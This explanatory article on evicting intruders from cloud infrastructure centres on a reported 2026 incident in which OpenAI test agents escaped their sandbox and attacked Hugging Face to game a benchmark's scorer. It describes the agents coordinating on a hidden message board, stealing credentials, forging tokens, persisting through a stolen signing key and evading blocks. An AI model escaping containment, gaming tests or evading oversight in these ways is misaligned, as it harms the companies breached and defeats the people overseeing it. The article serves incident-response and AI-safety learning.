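# Evicting a Persistent Autonomous Agent From Compromised Cloud Infrastructure

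## What does it mean to evict an intruder from a cloud system?

In computer security, the goal of eviction is to "remove an adversary from a computer network", according to MITRE D3FEND's *Evict*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques. This is difficult because an intruder who has had a few days inside rarely depends on one way in. The intruder may have a stolen password, an extra account and a program that connects to the intruder's server. Each of these is a foothold, meaning any one place or credential through which an intruder can act in the system. Eviction succeeds only when responders have removed every foothold, because an intruder with even one left still has access and may now know that responders are trying to remove it.

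Organisations find evicting an intruder hard even when the intruder is a person. In July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a tool for planning evictions and a database of countermeasures. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) presents the tool as an answer to a "critical gap" in defenders' understanding of the actions they needed to take. According to MeriTalk, Jermaine Roebuck, who helps lead CISA's threat hunting, said that organisations had struggled for years to pick the right steps and put them in the right order.

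An intruder may now be an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it plan and carry out actions. This happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent can hold many footholds at once and create new ones while responders remove the old ones. Most of these footholds are of familiar kinds, so it helps to understand an ordinary eviction first.

### The system under attack

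A hypothetical company sells concert tickets online and rents all its machines, storage and databases from a cloud provider. Its cloud account contains everything it rents, along with the bill and the rules about who may do what. To start a machine or delete a database, an employee sends a request to the control plane, the part of the cloud that creates, changes and deletes everything else. The control plane checks which identity sent the request and whether that identity has permission. Both people and programs have identities. For example, the ticket site needs one to read its own database. A person or program proves the right to use an identity with a credential, such as a password, a long-lived key, or a session token. A session token is a temporary credential that the cloud issues after login and that works until it expires or someone revokes it.

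An intruder with the right credential does not need to plant a malicious program. The intruder can request a new machine or identity from the control plane, and the request will look much like an employee's. The intruder can therefore still have access to the cloud system even when every machine the company rents is free of malware.

The company runs its site on Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many machines. An installation of Kubernetes is called a cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, a cluster consists of a control plane and worker machines called nodes. This control plane is separate from the cloud account's, so the company has two to defend. Requests to the cluster go through its API server, whose records are kept in a data store called etcd. Programs run in containers, packages that hold a program and whatever it needs to run. A pod,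 the smallest unit that can be deployed on the cluster, is a group of one or more containers with shared storage and a shared network address.

Staff seldom start pods by hand. They specify what they want, such as four copies of the ticket page, and a controller brings it about. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off until the room reaches the set temperature. A controller compares the cluster's current state with the desired state and makes changes to close the gap. If a node fails, Kubernetes' *Pods* explains, a controller creates replacement pods and the cluster places them on a healthy node. If someone deletes a pod but leaves its definition in place, the controller will create another.

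The cluster also holds credentials. A secret is a small object that contains a password, token or key. Kubernetes stores secrets unencrypted by default, and Kubernetes' *Secrets* warns that anyone with permission to create a pod in a namespace (a named division of the cluster) can read every secret there. A service account is an identity for programs rather than people, and a pod uses its service account's token to make requests to the API server. Recent versions of Kubernetes give pods short-lived tokens that the cluster replaces automatically, but an administrator can still create tokens that never expire, which Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* advises against.

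Kubernetes documentation uses "evicted" in a sense unrelated to intruders. An evicted pod is usually one that the system has removed because a node ran short of memory or some other resource.

### A break-in from first access to recovery

On Monday a developer at the ticket company publishes some code without remembering that it contains a cloud key. An intruder finds the key and uses it to enter the account. The developer could notice the mistake and cancel the key at any moment, so the intruder uses the control plane to create a new identity, with a name like those of the company's backup jobs. The intruder now has persistence, which is access that survives a restart, a deleted program or a changed password.

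On Tuesday the intruder starts a workload in the cluster. Its pod fetches instructions from an outside server every few minutes, and this channel is called command and control. The intruder uses the pod to read a secret that holds the customer database password. The intruder now has four footholds: the key, the false identity, the workload and the database password.

On Friday an engineer sees a pod that nobody recognises and deletes it. Within seconds a Kubernetes controller starts a replacement, because it still has the intruder's definition of the pod. She then finds the leaked key and revokes it, but the intruder uses the false identity it still controls to create another. Both are examples of regeneration, the creation of new footholds while responders remove old ones, although the intruder had to act only to replace the key.

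The engineer acted quickly and sensibly, but she has made no progress since that morning. Guidance on incident response exists largely to prevent this. The standard US text comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which first issued it as Special Publication 800-61 in 2004. The 2012 edition described the work as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and activity after the incident. Incidents were fairly rare then, and a response usually took a day or two. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) note in the current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3), that recovery now often takes weeks or months. They arrange the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make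 up the response itself. Teams apply lessons from any function to the others without waiting for the incident to end.

At the ticket company, Detect happened when the engineer saw the strange pod. Respond should begin with scoping, which means finding every machine, account and credential the intruder has reached. The team would go through the control plane's logs to see what the leaked key did, find that it created an identity, then see what that identity did. Nelson and colleagues treat this as estimating the incident's magnitude and call it one of the most challenging parts of a response. They tell responders to look for signs of persistence on other potential targets as well as on the assets they know about. A superficial search may let the incident continue indefinitely elsewhere.

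Scoping takes time, and the intruder remains active during it. The guide notes that some organisations divert an attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can watch the attacker and gather more evidence. But the delay can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain further privileges or break into other systems in the meantime. There is no general rule for when to stop watching, and the guide leaves organisations to weigh the risks.

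Containment means stopping the intruder from spreading or doing more harm before full removal. The ticket company might block the pod's traffic to the outside server and forbid the creation of new identities for the weekend. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment actions, such as halting an infected container, while leaving staff able to act by hand. They also ask how long a measure will last, since an emergency block that must be lifted within hours is much less useful than a permanent fix.

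The team then evicts the intruder. They delete the workload's definition along with its pod, remove the false identity and every key made under it, revoke the developer's key so that it stops working at once, and replace the database password. These actions roughly match MITRE D3FEND's three families of eviction techniques, which remove credentials, objects such as files, and running processes. The workload's definition fits awkwardly because D3FEND describes objects on a host machine, while the definition is a record in the cluster's control plane. A responder who checks only the machines will miss it.

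The NIST guide's term for this stage is eradication, which is close to eviction but not identical. Nelson and colleagues use it to mean mitigating an incident's effects, which includes deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing exploited vulnerabilities. Eviction is stricter because it requires that the intruder have no way left to return, so a team could repair all the damage it knows of and still fail to evict the intruder.

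Recover means returning to normal operation. Staff rebuild systems or restore them from backups, which they check first because a backup made on Wednesday would contain an intruder who got in on Tuesday. According to the guide, staff may need to replace the hardware of every compromised system if they know only some of a highly skilled attacker's methods.

A cloud customer cannot do all of this alone, because the provider owns the hardware and runs the control plane. The guide recommends that a contract state who does what, including whether the provider may decide on its own to switch off a service to contain an incident. Because providers see many customers at once, they may spot an attack before any single customer does.

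### What an agent is, and where it runs

Now suppose an AI agent carried out the same break-in. This would be an agent-run intrusion, in which an agent performs most of the steps, whether or not a person ordered the break-in.

An agent has two main parts, a model and the scaffolding around it. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. On its own it cannot log in to anything. The scaffolding is ordinary software that repeatedly sends the model the task and the latest results, then carries out whatever action the model's reply calls for. It also connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for AI developers, defines an "SI agent" (SI stands for super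 intelligence) along these lines and adds that a system may contain several sub-agents with software to coordinate them. The definition sets no threshold of ability, so in practice "SI agent" means the same as "AI agent".

The model and the scaffolding can run on different computers, and for eviction the location of the model matters a great deal.

Often a company, called the provider, runs the model and sells access to it over the internet. The scaffolding sends text to the provider and gets text back. If the provider closes the customer's account, the agent loses its model and stops, at least until its operator finds another.

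Operators can also run a model on their own machines, because many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Then no outside company controls access to the model, and only the operator, or someone who can seize or disconnect those machines, can switch it off.

The model can also run on the victim's machines if they have suitable hardware, which is likely enough at a company that works with AI. NIST, NSA and CISA address a related risk by asking developers to map the ways an agent's access could persist, with particular attention to channels for copying model weights or for running a model where nobody monitors it.

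Removing an agent's access and stopping the agent are therefore different tasks. If the model runs at a provider and the ticket company deletes all four footholds, the company is safe for the moment, but the agent is still running and can look for another leaked key, there or at another firm. If the provider acts first and closes the account, the agent halts mid-task, but the false identity and the database password still work, and the agent's operator can use them or hand them to another agent. The two tasks overlap most when the model is on the victim's own machines, where shutting down one computer ends the running copy and removes a foothold, but this doesn't revoke stolen credentials or stop copies elsewhere. Gruetzemacher (2026) makes a similar division in a proposed framework for AI systems that have escaped human control, with containment and "threat neutralization" as separate parts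 of the response.

### Directed and uninstructed agents

It also matters whether anybody told the agent to break in. NIST is still working out how its guidance should treat incidents that involve AI. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) notes that AI can play several roles in an incident, including victim and deceiver, and that a deceiver may work for the attacker or the defender. Another set of NIST slides proposes two categories: attacks on an AI system, and harm from its "misuse or malfunction". An agent-run intrusion belongs in the second category, which covers both an agent used by a criminal and one that has malfunctioned.

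They are quite different for responders. The criminal's tool is already common. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 30 November, covers ready-made toolkits, such as ARTEX and PentAGI, that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. By then, the agency had responded to numerous incidents at US federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. According to CISA, the toolkits make attacks faster and increase their scale without changing attackers' techniques or targets. CISA does not say in the alert where the models behind the toolkits run, so a victim cannot assume that a provider can cut the agent off.

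In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "SI control incident" for cases in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. Actions therefore count as instructed if an attacker caused them by hiding commands in text that the agent reads (prompt injection), or by tampering with the model beforehand so that it misbehaves on cue. A hijacked agent's actions of this kind are treated as the attacker's, even if they surprise the agent's operator.

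The same event can be a control incident for one organisation and a cybersecurity incident for another. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. If a laboratory's agent left its test environment and entered the ticket company's account, the laboratory would have a control incident, and the ticket company would have a cybersecurity incident and still have four footholds to remove.

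An attacker who directs an agent wants it to stay, and can restart or replace it after each removal. The operator of an uninstructed agent normally wants it stopped, can stop it, and may have a record of everything it did, which would spare the victim much of the work of scoping. This help depends on the operator knowing what has happened and telling the victim. Until then, the ticket company has only its own logs, and would be wise to assume that somebody means to come back.

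## How was an autonomous agent removed from Hugging Face's systems in July 2026?

Hugging Face spent about a week in much the same position as the ticket company. In mid-July 2026 it found an intruder in its production systems, which serve the public. The activity pointed to an AI agent, and Hugging Face removed the intruder without knowing which model powered it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did not work out until 20 July that the agent had come from its own test environment.

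According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test whether its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents found a way onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI had not intended this. In the terms that NIST, NSA and CISA introduced in October, it was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

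About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), although Hugging Face described a single agent system. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' records. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they communicated through a message board they had improvised inside a store of software packages. About 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

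### How long the agents were inside

Accounts of the intrusion's length range from a weekend to a week. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that the intruder had moved through several internal clusters "over a weekend". *SEC536*, a course page from the security training organisation SANS, gives about four days. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates containment to 16 July, a week after the first activity. As late as 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack.

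Three days later, Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, or nearly four and a half days. The agents spent the first part of that time outside Hugging Face's systems, in a sandbox that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the public. They had taken it over and used it as a base. Hugging Face puts their time in its own infrastructure at "roughly two and a half days", in a passage quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

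OpenAI's records support the shorter figure. The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, just under 58 hours before the last recorded action. That action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The longest estimate seems to come from treating the date the intrusion was disclosed as the date it was contained.

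| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First recovered action, outside Hugging Face's systems | Schneier |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine first discloses internal data | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face machine | OpenAI |
| Early 12 July | Many agents' runs end, for unknown reasons | METR |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts network access | noze |
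| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Hugging Face |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reaches OpenAI about activity in its own systems | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | OpenAI |

It is less clear how much of those 58 hours passed before a person at Hugging Face knew about the intrusion. On Thursday 16 July the company wrote that it had detected it "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort real warnings from noise, had already connected the signals but, according to Tech Trenches, failed to alert the on-call team.

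If the response began on Monday, the agents had already done most of their spreading. METR found that their message traffic peaked on Saturday, and OpenAI calculates that they went from running code in one pod to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

### How the agents got in and spread

Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets to process and display them. The agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in this process, first to read information from the servers and then to run commands on them. They needed accounts to upload anything, and they had found 14 working user credentials left exposed in a public dataset.

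The intrusion then followed the same course as the one at the ticket company, on a larger scale. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets and took full control of at least one node. They read Kubernetes secrets and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, code repositories, the staff messaging platform and dozens of outside services. They used a stolen credential to enroll the Modal sandbox in the company's private network, so a machine outside the company could act as if it were inside.

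They also changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change into the main code, but it was never merged. If it had been, Hugging Face might have reinstalled the intruder's code each time it built its software, even after cleaning its machines. The company checked its published packages and container images and found no tampering.

The agents' command and control was hard to block. Hugging Face said that the actions came from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" and that the control channel moved between public services. Sometimes the channel ran through Hugging Face itself. The agents left commands in a public dataset on the site, and the compromised machines fetched them and uploaded the results. Blocking one suspicious outside address would have left that channel open. HiddenLayer (2026), a security firm, provides evidence for this beyond the two companies' accounts. During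 the incident, it spotted two public repositories that the agents were using as drop points.

### Removing the agents

Cutting network access on 13 July is the response step with the best evidence. METR compared Hugging Face's account with the agents' transcripts and found that the agents lost access then. This only contained the agents, since they still held copies of the stolen credentials and their programs could still be on the compromised machines. The remaining steps come from Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July, which lists them without dates, so their order is uncertain.

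One step was to close the entry path by fixing the flaws in dataset processing. This had to come early because one agent had posted a working method to the message board and hundreds of others had adopted it, so removing any one agent's access would have achieved little while the flaws remained. The flaws also exposed credentials stored on the processing machines. If staff had replaced those credentials first, the agents could have read the new ones the same way.

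Hugging Face also removed the intruder's footholds from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised nodes. Rebuilding a node replaces everything on it with a clean copy, so responders do not have to find each change the intruder made. This is safer when an intruder has had full control of a machine and could have altered the tools that staff would use to inspect it. According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. That is much more than the one node that OpenAI confirmed the agents had fully controlled, although OpenAI gives that number as a minimum. The difference suggests that Hugging Face rebuilt machines on suspicion instead of waiting for proof. The agents had also created pods in two connected clusters, so responders needed to check the clusters' control planes as well as the machines.

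Replacing credentials took longer. Hugging Face revoked and replaced those it knew to be affected, but by 16 July it had only begun a wider precautionary rotation. The agents had copied credentials to their message board and to an account on an outside service. Hugging Face could not be sure of deleting every copy, but revoking the credentials would make any remaining copies useless.

Even that was not enough in one case, because the agents had obtained material that Hugging Face used to sign access tokens and had forged a token with it. An intruder who can still sign tokens can replace a revoked one, so responders have to replace the signing key too. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

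The last two measures were meant to prevent a repeat. Hugging Face tightened its clusters' admission controls, which determine whether the API server accepts a request to create or change something. These controls can block a pod configured for full access to its node, like the one the agents created on 12 July. The company also changed its alerting so that a serious warning would page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

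Of everything on the list, faster paging might have made the most difference. The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face machine on Saturday afternoon, and around midnight they used a stolen credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. If the monitoring software had flagged the first commands and paged an engineer, she would have had nearly eight hours before that to cut the connection. The company might then have had only a few machines to rebuild and far fewer credentials to replace.

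### Reading 17,000 events

Responders had to work out what the agents had touched to know which credentials to replace. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face's team recovered some of the agents' own logs from the Modal sandbox and could match them against its platform's records, whereas most victims have only their own records. The team eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which it sorted into some 6,280 groups.

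Hugging Face gave the log to its own AI agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and extracted indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as an address or file name, that help responders find the same intruder elsewhere. The agents also separated real damage from decoy activity. Much of the code the intruder had run was encrypted and split into pieces, and the agents deciphered most of it. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the days the usual methods would have taken, but it did not run the two methods side by side.

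Hugging Face first sent the material for this analysis to leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines. This kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

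METR ran into the same obstacle even though its investigators were working inside OpenAI with the company's agreement. The filters on GPT-5.6 Sol hindered them until OpenAI provided a version without those filters. METR called that access crucial.

Hugging Face advised organisations to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. It did not argue for weaker safeguards. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which other defenders can apply to join. Such approval may solve the problem of refusals, but a responder who uses a hosted model must still send the evidence, including any live credentials in it, to an outside company.

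METR's experience is also a reason to check the results. Its investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits to have AI agents read about 1,300 long transcripts. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR still judged that the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. During an eviction, a missed event could conceal a foothold, so an AI-written reconstruction is useful for deciding where to look first but isn't enough evidence to end the search. Hugging Face's log was also limited to the actions that the company could recover.

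### Finding the source

Hugging Face cut the agents off without knowing who was behind them. On 16 July it still could not say whether they ran on a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or on a downloaded one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

OpenAI's link to the intrusion emerged from a separate alarm. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, where agents were breaking into further machines. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name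 of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

OpenAI could have found out sooner. On 27 June, an alert about suspicious scanning led its staff to the ExploitGym tests and the agents' message board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. The company now accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, though it made this estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

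OpenAI needed several more days to stop the agents permanently, even though it owned the models and controlled the machines. It blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reports that all work involving the research model's family had shut down. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. Staff later found another saved version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

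### Whether the agents came back

By the end of August, neither company had reported that the agents returned to Hugging Face after 13 July. OpenAI told METR that the last "meaningful" attack on Hugging Face took place that day, which does not rule out failed attempts afterwards. There is good reason to trust the broad course of events, because the two companies' evidence matches on the stolen credentials and the storage account, and METR's reading of the transcripts supports the time of the cut-off.

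The claim that the removal was complete has less support. Outsiders depend mostly on Hugging Face's own account, which says that the company brought in outside forensic specialists. METR did not examine the extent of the breach or the repairs. OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered and agreed on the questions with METR. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that any important redactions are marked.

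The eviction also may not have been seriously tested. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face cut access, and METR could not find out why. The runs of all the main coordinators it had identified had ended by that morning. The agents were also losing interest in Hugging Face, because they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and had found little that helped. They therefore had less reason to try again than a criminal seeking a ransom would have had.

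Removing agents from OpenAI's own systems was harder. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded OpenAI's package store, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The team took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and had a rebuilt version running early the next day. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the same kind of test with new agents, which could still reach the store. These agents found flaws that the repair had not covered, and shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents were again using the store to access the internet. They soon had a new message board as well.

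On 13 July the agents stole the key that the package store used to sign its access tokens, and left copies of it in the store's files. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key there and used it to make themselves administrators again. Anyone with the key could create a new administrator credential at any time, so the agents didn't need to keep a program hidden on the server. In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

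## Why do skilled human intruders return after they have been removed?

Agents got back into OpenAI's package store through flaws that the repair had missed, and later with a stolen signing key. Human intruders had been returning in much the same ways for years. The most persistent are usually groups that work for governments. Security staff use the term advanced persistent threat (APT) for both these groups and their long, patient intrusions. A criminal who loses access to one company can rob another, but an intelligence service that wants a particular ministry's email has few other places to get it. It therefore expects to lose some access and keeps spare ways in.

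The longer intruders have a foothold, the more ways they can "create points of persistence", as the FBI's top cyber official, Brett Leatherman, put it in CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*.

An intruder can return even after responders have removed every foothold, by breaking in again through the original weakness or a new one. Responders who see the same group twice therefore need to know whether it used a foothold they missed or broke in again through a weakness they left open.

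### Scoping before removal

The standard advice for dealing with an APT is to fully understand the intruder's access before taking any step the intruder could see. The US National Security Agency (NSA) repeated this advice in August 2025 when it announced IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory with agencies from several other countries. Five English-speaking countries had published similar advice five years earlier, telling responders to collect logs and other evidence first, then choose measures that avoid "tipping off the adversary" (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2020).

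An intruder usually can't see that logs are being copied to a separate machine, but can notice a revoked key because it stops working. The ticket company's intruder replaced the revoked key. A more cautious intruder might have done nothing for a month. That would have been worse for the company, since the engineer would have seen no more suspicious activity and might have closed the case. A warned intruder can also delete evidence or switch to footholds that have never appeared in the logs, which makes the rest of the scoping harder.

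Responders who follow this advice therefore prepare all the removals quietly, then carry them out together. The ticket company's intruder should lose all four footholds at nearly the same time, with no chance to use one to replace another.

### Why finding most of the footholds is not enough

Suppose an intruder has 20 footholds and responders have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and on average they miss one. If their chance of finding each foothold rises to 99%, their chance of finding all 20 rises to about 82%.

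| Footholds | All found, at 95% each | All found, at 99% each | All found, at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

The chances of finding each real foothold are not independent, because responders may find ten false identities in one log, or miss all ten if that log is missing. This makes a perfect search more likely than the table suggests, but responders who miss one foothold are likely to miss several. Responders also rarely know their detection rate, because they cannot count what they failed to find.

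Responders are much more likely to find every foothold if they search twice before removing anything, provided the intruder creates no new footholds during the longer search. Suppose there are 20 footholds and a second search finds 95% of whatever the first one missed. Finishing both searches before removal gives responders a 95% chance of finding all 20. If they instead remove what they found after the first search, and the intruder uses any surviving foothold to build back up to 20, the second search has to start again. The chance that at least one of the two searches finds everything is then only 59%.

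### CISA's plan for the victims of SolarWinds

One of the most detailed public plans for a coordinated eviction followed the SolarWinds compromise, which became public in December 2020. Intruders added malicious code to several versions of Orion, a network monitoring program sold by SolarWinds, and used it to enter the networks of some customers, including US government agencies. In April 2021 the US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

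The intruders chose a smaller group of victims for further attack. They took over these organisations' identity management systems, stole data and created backdoors, or hidden ways in, so that they could return. In March 2021, CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) warned leaders that the intruders might be "deeply burrowed" and that removing them would be costly. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), published in May, gave technical staff a three-phase plan and told agencies to complete the eviction steps fully and in order.

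**Pre-eviction** is mostly scoping. An agency first identifies its trust boundary, which includes every system that accepts the same credentials or relies on the same login service. Staff then list each credential stored or used on the SolarWinds server and trace the systems it reached. If they cannot confirm that all of this activity was harmless, they must assume the intruder holds the most powerful credentials on that server.

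They also look for forged logins. Many organisations use single sign-on, in which one login service issues signed statements that confirm a user's identity to every other system. An intruder who can forge those statements can pose as anyone. In that case, CISA warned, fixing individual machines and accounts "will likely not lead to the adversary's removal". It advised the affected agency to treat everything inside the trust boundary as compromised and to rebuild its identity services. Because this intruder was so capable, CISA thought rebuilding the whole environment would often be safest.

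Responders who rebuild everything inside the boundary do not have to find each of the 20 footholds there. They do have to draw the boundary correctly and avoid restoring anything the intruder has altered, which is still difficult but leaves fewer chances to fail. Hugging Face had the same advantage when it rebuilt machines on suspicion of compromise.

An attentive intruder might notice some of the preparation, because CISA also asks agencies at this stage to tighten their firewalls and reduce the number of machines that can reach the internet. To keep the plans themselves secret, staff must discuss them on channels outside the compromised network, where the intruder cannot read their messages.

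Eviction starts with disconnecting the network from the internet. This cuts the intruder's command and control, so nobody outside can react while staff work through the remaining steps. CISA expected agencies to stay offline for three to five days.

Staff next reset the account that holds the key Windows networks use to protect login tickets. An intruder who has copied the key can make valid tickets for any user, much as the agents forged an access token at Hugging Face. Staff have to reset the account twice because the network still accepts the previous key after one reset. While the resets spread across the network, staff delete the malware they have already found.

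They then reload trusted software on network devices, remove any unexplained device that can approve logins, and rebuild the machines the intruder altered. They secure the administrator accounts and change passwords and keys everywhere only after these steps, because an administrator who typed a new password on a machine that was still compromised could give it straight to the intruder.

The cloud needs its own step because disconnecting an office does not disconnect its cloud account. Anyone with a valid session token can still use Microsoft 365 (online email and office software) from another country while the agency's network is offline. Agencies therefore separate the cloud from the office network, create administrator accounts that exist only in the cloud, secure those accounts, and then revoke every existing token. Finally, staff restart all servers and workstations and check that every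 task is complete on each one. Any machine with unfinished tasks stays off the network.

**Post-eviction** begins with senior leaders deciding whether to reconnect, once staff have told them what work is done, what remains and how much risk is left. Staff then spend 60 days putting stricter controls on administrator accounts. They also keep watching for the intruder, who CISA said had shown "extreme patience". Agencies had until 16 July 2021 to finish, or 90 days from the discovery of further intruder activity.

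CISA exempted agencies from taking everything offline if they could identify every compromised machine and identity connected to the internet and take those offline without affecting the rest. Few agencies could have been sure of meeting that condition. CISA cautioned that an intruder with many stolen credentials will often look like ordinary staff.

Disconnection would be even harder for the ticket company, because it would have no sales during the three days offline. It also couldn't isolate its cloud control plane by cutting a connection, since cloud customers reach the control plane over the internet. It would have to restrict which identities can send requests to the control plane, and to do that it would need to know which identities are false.

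### A tool for planning evictions

The SolarWinds plan addressed one intruder and mainly covered networks built on Microsoft's products. CISA's Eviction Strategies Tool, released in 2025, helps responders plan for whatever they have found. MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind D3FEND, built the tool under contract.

CISA's COUN7ER database holds more than 100 countermeasures, each a single action a responder can take after a break-in. A web application called Playbook-NG matches those actions to an intruder's behaviour. According to CISA, a responder can describe that behaviour in ordinary language or select techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. The application then produces a plan that the team can edit and export. CISA's *Rapid Remediation Playbooks at Your Fingertips* also offers templates for common attacks such as ransomware, in which criminals encrypt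 a victim's files and demand payment.

This can save a team from forgetting a step under pressure, but it cannot scope the intrusion, because the plan covers only behaviour that responders have observed. If the ticket company's engineer entered the leaked key and the strange pod but had not noticed the false identity, she could carry out the plan perfectly and still leave the intruder inside.

### What Midnight Blizzard took from Microsoft

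Microsoft said it detected the SVR's hackers, a group it calls Midnight Blizzard, in its corporate email on 12 January 2024. They had been there since late November 2023. They had guessed the password of an old test account and used its permissions to read the mail of some senior leaders and of security and legal staff. They were initially looking for information about themselves, which shows why CISA wanted responders to plan away from the compromised systems.

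Microsoft told investors that it had removed the group's access to the mailboxes by about 13 January, a day after detecting it. On 8 March, it reported that the attack was still ongoing and that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get, or try to get, into other systems. The group had reached some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained credentials that customers had shared with Microsoft. The group had also made up to ten times as many attempts to guess passwords in February as in January.

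Removing the group from the mailboxes quickly was worthwhile because it stopped the group from reading new mail. But any passwords in the emails it had copied were on its own computers, where no search of Microsoft's machines could have found them. Microsoft had to work out what the group had read and replace every credential in it. Until it finished, the group could use those credentials to return, without any of the access that Microsoft had removed.

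### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

The longest-running public dispute over whether an eviction worked concerns Salt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to the Chinese government. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the group breached at least nine large US telecommunications and broadband providers, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The group targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

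US officials began investigating the breach in late spring 2024. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported that in December, more than six months later, officials confirmed that the intruders still had access and admitted that they did not know the full scope of the breach.

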